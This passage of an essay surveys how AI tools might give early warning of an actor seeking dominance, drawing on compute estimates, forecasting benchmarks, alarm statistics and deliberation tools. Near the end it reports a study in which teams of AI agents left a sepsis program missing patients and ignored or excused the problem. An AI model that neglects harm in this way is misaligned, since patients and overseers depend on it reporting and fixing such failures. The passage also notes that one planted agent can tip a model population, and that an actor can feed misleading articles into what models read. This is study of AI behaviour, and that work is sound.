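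The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Anyone who had watched only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI may not have corrected the curve for a change in how its models split text into pieces, and that its test sample was small, but he doubts that the acceleration is an artifact.

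METR could do this calculation only because OpenAI chose to publish its figures. In OpenAI's announcement, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) concedes that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company but argues that shared safety measures are more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that AI companies rarely share such data. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have made Anthropic more willing to publish. But an aspiring dominant actor could publish nothing, or leave out its best model.

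Buildings are harder to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the power capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which let them estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. Their total for four buildings was 286 megawatts. They excluded another zone of nearly identical buildings because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Vapor above one tower and colored "ghosts" around fans, a sign that the blades were turning, suggested that buildings were in use.

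Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out how much computing capacity the three operating buildings contained. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. Even at the top of the range, Huawei's site would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, so it is much more certain that Huawei's site is far smaller than exactly how many chips it holds. The estimate used chip performance figures that Huawei had disclosed, but the company couldn't have prevented it by withholding them.

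Forecasters of coups and democratic decline work mostly from public statistics. In 2010, Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model that used a country's type of government, infant mortality, conflicts in neighboring states and official discrimination against minorities. It was more than 80 percent accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that would suffer civil war or a collapse of democracy from those that would stay stable. Such a model can identify fragile countries, but it contains no information about a particular group of plotters.

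| Method | Does it need AI? | Does it need voluntary disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's loss trend | No, it fits two lines to a few points | Yes, entirely |
| Epoch AI's capacity estimate | No, though AI could search more sites | Partly, for chip performance |
| Statistical forecasts of instability | No | Little, but they need honest statistics |
| Language-model forecasts | Yes | Only where public information runs out |

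The two most informative recent measurements of AI companies' power therefore needed little or no AI. AI would probably help most by extending this work to more sites. People at Epoch AI can study a few sites closely, but an AI system might examine every large construction site each week and pass suspicious ones to a person.

### How good are AI forecasters?

According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the future. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that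 the comparison used outdated human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges this weakness.

A live contest mostly answers the objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a competition between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance, compared with about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents also held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August 2026, though de Neufville was working with one of the firms that build such agents.

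But a forecaster can give early warning only if it sees something before the crowd does. Dominus (2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, where entrants receive the current market price. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it. A system can therefore equal the best humans on these questions and still add little to what a coalition could learn from the market price. It is more useful on the many questions that have no market, such as whether a particular supplier's orders make sense.

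Rapid growth poses a further difficulty. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the early stages of artificial epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation between capability and accuracy of −0.62. When growth was linear before the trend changed, more capable models made better forecasts (+0.61). The stronger models recognised exponential growth and extrapolated it too confidently. The same pattern appeared with measles, house prices and hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation but followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

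A model tracking a fast-growing AI company may make the same mistake and predict dominance when the company is about to run short of chips. Yes-or-no questions can hide this error, because when the question is whether the company will pass a certain level, a forecast slightly above that level scores as well as one far above it. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models often looked better on such questions even when their full range of predictions was worse. A coalition should therefore ask for the full range of predictions. It would also want to know how others would respond if it acted, but Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the challenges that AI forecasters have yet to meet.

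### What is one alarm worth?

Suppose 2 percent of the actors a system watches are on their way to dominance. The system correctly flags 90 percent of those and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the others. Among 1,000 actors, it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 percent, are genuine.

In general, if b is the share of actors who are dangerous, d the chance of detecting one and f the chance of a false alarm, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

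bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a model like Goldstone's were right 80 percent of the time, both about countries that become unstable and about those that stay stable. With the same base rate of 2 percent, only 7.5 percent of its alarms would be genuine, much lower than 27 percent. Most of the countries it flagged would stay stable because most countries do.

A second alarm helps greatly if it is independent of the first. Two independent systems would both flag 16 of the 20 dangerous actors but only two or three of the 980 harmless ones, so an actor flagged by both has about an 87 percent chance of being a real threat.

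But if two members ask the same AI model, the second answer may only repeat the first. The table shows what happens when the second analyst copies the first in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest. It also shows the effect on a coalition of two, assuming that each member gains 4 if both stop a real threat together, loses 2 in trade if both act against a harmless actor, and loses 2 whenever it acts alone.

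| How often the second alarm copies the first | Chance that the threat is real when both sound | Confidence each member needs that the other will act |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 87% | 38% |
| One time in ten | 70% | 48% |
| Half the time | 40% | 83% |
| Always | 27% | Acting is never worthwhile |

Even a little copying between systems greatly weakens the evidence from multiple alarms, because false alarms from independent systems rarely coincide. Ten governments that consult the same model may report ten alarms but have only one alarm's worth of evidence. Adding weaker systems can also reduce accuracy. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, compared with 0.26 for the ten best bots.

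Using different models isn't enough if they all analyze the same data. An error in OpenAI's loss figures would affect every model's analysis of them. Epoch AI's method draws on different evidence, so a rapid fall in a company's loss and a large new data center would be stronger evidence together than two analyses of the same loss curve.

An actor that knows the method can also tamper with the evidence. It could hide cooling equipment under a roof, spread its chips over many ordinary buildings, or put decoy cooling towers on empty buildings to look stronger than it is. It could also plant reassuring articles in sources that models use. Chinese state media content is already in the training data of American models. Tampering makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. If the system catches 90 percent of dangerous actors, a month without an alarm should lower a member's estimate of the danger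 from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. If the actor can cut the detection rate to 30 percent, the estimate should fall only to 1.5 percent, but a member who doesn't know about the tampering will wrongly lower it to 0.2 percent.

### Accusations and false alarms

Members may also raise alarms dishonestly. A company could accuse a rival of seeking dominance in order to slow it down, and an aspiring dominant actor could accuse anyone who organizes against it of the same thing. Suppose an accuser uses the system described above but also makes the accusation one time in five when the system raises no alarm. The chance that the accusation reflects a real threat is then only 7 percent, compared with 27 percent for an honest accuser. AI makes such accusations easier by producing a long, professional-looking dossier in minutes. A report's polish is therefore weak evidence, and a better test is whether someone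 with no stake in the result can reproduce it.

Honest mistakes also do harm if they recur. A system that checks 20 harmless actors every quarter, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, will produce about four false alarms a year. If each member comes to take only 60 percent of alarms seriously, and members decide independently, both members of a pair will respond to a genuine alarm only 36 percent of the time.

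Making the system more cautious reduces this problem, but it also means missing more dangerous actors. Suppose the system raises false alarms about only 1 percent of harmless actors but catches only 60 percent of dangerous ones. An alarm then has a 55 percent chance of being genuine, but the system misses eight of the 20 dangerous actors instead of two. A coalition could do better by keeping the more sensitive system and investigating its alarms. If the coalition goes public only when a second, independent analysis confirms the alarm, it still catches about 16 of the 20. But the second analysis takes time, and a fast-rising actor may not leave enough.

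### From private warnings to a public one

If each member's AI assistant warns only its own user, the result is mutual knowledge at best. A member who receives an alarm can't assume that her partner has received one too. In the alarm calculation, the threat is only 27 percent likely to be real after her alarm sounds. If it is real, her partner's system has a 90 percent chance of sounding. Averaging over both possibilities, she should put the chance that her partner has also received an alarm at 28 percent. In the first stag hunt, a member needed to be one-third confident that the other would act, so she would stay out even if an alarm were sure to make her partner act. When the threat is real, both members will probably have received a warning, and both may still do nothing.

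If the two members used the same model and knew it, each could be almost certain that the other had received the same warning, but the two warnings would amount to only one piece of evidence. Independent systems would give them better evidence about whether the threat is real, but would leave each less sure of what the other had heard. A coalition can get both benefits by having separate teams reach their own conclusions before anyone publishes, and then publishing all the results together in one place.

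Open publication lets every member see the same assessment and know that the others can see it. Being able to check it matters just as much, because a government that distrusts the publisher will otherwise expect its allies to do the same. Cottier and Bye link to a spreadsheet with their full calculations, so a skeptical reader can change the figure for Huawei's chips and see whether the conclusion still holds. Dominus also published the code for recalculating the ForecastBench results on any date. Rival governments could each rerun such an analysis with their own AI systems and announce whether they got the same answer. If they did, that would support the analysis more strongly than a statement that they agreed with it.

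Checking an analysis settles whether the arithmetic is right, but people may still disagree about what the result means. METR and its critic on LessWrong, for example, interpreted the same curve differently. Coalition members could also all see a published figure and remain unsure whether the others found it alarming, like the students in the smoke-filled room. They can reduce this doubt by deciding in advance what result would call for a response.

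OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing such a limit. Kaplan says Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Mowshowitz notes that different companies' models split text differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Outsiders could more easily agree that one company's loss had fallen sharply than that its model had overtaken a rival's. Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show whether a company intended to use its models to dominate others.

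### Can AI reveal hidden agreement?

A shared assessment gives people the same facts, and other tools are meant to show them that they already agree about what the facts mean. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one of these tools, the Habermas Machine, with more than 5,000 people in Britain in 2024. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a public issue. One language model drafted possible group statements, another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system chose the statement with the broadest predicted support. The participants then criticized it, and the system wrote a revised version.

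Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. This process is useful for people who fear they are alone, since each can write honestly before hearing from the others and then see a statement the whole group accepts. But the rise in agreement means the process changed some opinions as well as revealing them. An aspiring dominant actor that ran such a system could steer a worried group toward a bland statement. The participants also had no reason to fear punishment for what they wrote.

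Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on the social network X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It models each person's rating of a note as

rating = μ + u + n + (v × w)

Here μ is the average rating, u is how generous the rater tends to be, n is how helpful the note seems across viewpoints, v is the rater's viewpoint, and w is how strongly the note appeals to one side. Suppose μ is 0.5, raters are equally generous, and v is +1 for one camp and −1 for the other. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, fitting the formula gives a w of 0.5 and an n of zero. If both camps rate it 0.9, w is zero and n is 0.4, which is about what a note needs to be published. So a large one-sided crowd can't get a note published merely by voting for it.

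The published notes seem to influence people. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated in 2025 that after a note appeared, reposts of the misleading post fell by about 46 percent and likes by 44 percent. However, most proposed notes never win enough support from both sides to be published, and many of those published appear only after the post has spread widely. AI may help. De, Bakker and colleagues had a language model combine proposed notes into new ones and used past ratings to predict which would appeal across viewpoints. Participants preferred the result to the best existing note 75 percent of the time.

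A coalition could use the same method to test whether members with opposing interests accept an assessment of a threat. If a leader's favored partners and his victims both rate the assessment as sound, each group learns that the other sees the danger. Such agreement is harder to reach when the leader is paying one group to ignore the threat. The members would also need to run the system themselves, since the owner of a platform can change its formula or switch it off. Rating a warning as accurate does not commit a member to act on it, so the coalition would need a further step, such as conditional pledges.

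### Would AI agents act on the warning?

Members may soon leave much of this work to AI agents that watch for threats, communicate with other members' agents and carry out agreed responses. A warning might then reach every agent without any of them acting on it.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the 28 cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The paper compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

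Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's, or about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

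Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, so they often didn't discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they were more likely to ignore the problem, excuse it or treat it as somebody else's job. These differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams. They explained much less of the gap in the news task.

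A group chat helped two models somewhat with the sepsis program, but neither chat nor mutual review consistently closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most effective fix was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. The written requirements alone barely changed whether agents tested the program or noticed harm, though they seem to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of it.

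A coalition could copy this by naming an agent that must respond to every alarm and writing down beforehand what the response should be. But the agents in the study all worked for the same employer, and the safety lead could correct the others' work. One government's agent can't rewrite the instructions of another's, so each member would need its own lead, and each lead would still have to know that the others would act. The study also used only Claude models, so agents from other companies may behave differently.

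Agents may also base their choices on what other agents do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game in pairs. Two agents gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't, and each remembered only its last few rounds. Groups soon settled on one name without being told to. The researchers then added committed agents that always used a different name to see how many it would take to overturn the convention.

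The share of committed agents needed to make a group switch names ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 percent. In the Llama 3 groups, which had 48 members, 2 percent is a single agent. Incentives can't explain a threshold that low, because an agent does best to choose whichever name its partner is more likely to use, and one dissenter among 48 gives it no good reason to switch. The model apparently had a hidden bias toward one of the names, and groups of a related model, Llama 3.1, abandoned the less favored name without any committed agents.

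If a coalition's agents had a similar leaning, one determined agent might be able to start a response to a threat, and the aspiring dominant actor might be able to stop that response by planting an agent of its own. But choosing between two letters is very different from choosing whether to confront a powerful state, and newer models may not share these quirks. Members would have to test for them by running drills with the agents they use.

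They should also be wary of using the same model for every agent. Identical agents may have nearly identical thresholds, like Macy and Evtushenko's group in which everyone was willing to act second but nobody would act first. A coalition could avoid that outcome by instructing one agent to respond to a confirmed alarm without waiting for the others, if the member it works for is prepared to accept the consequences of acting alone.
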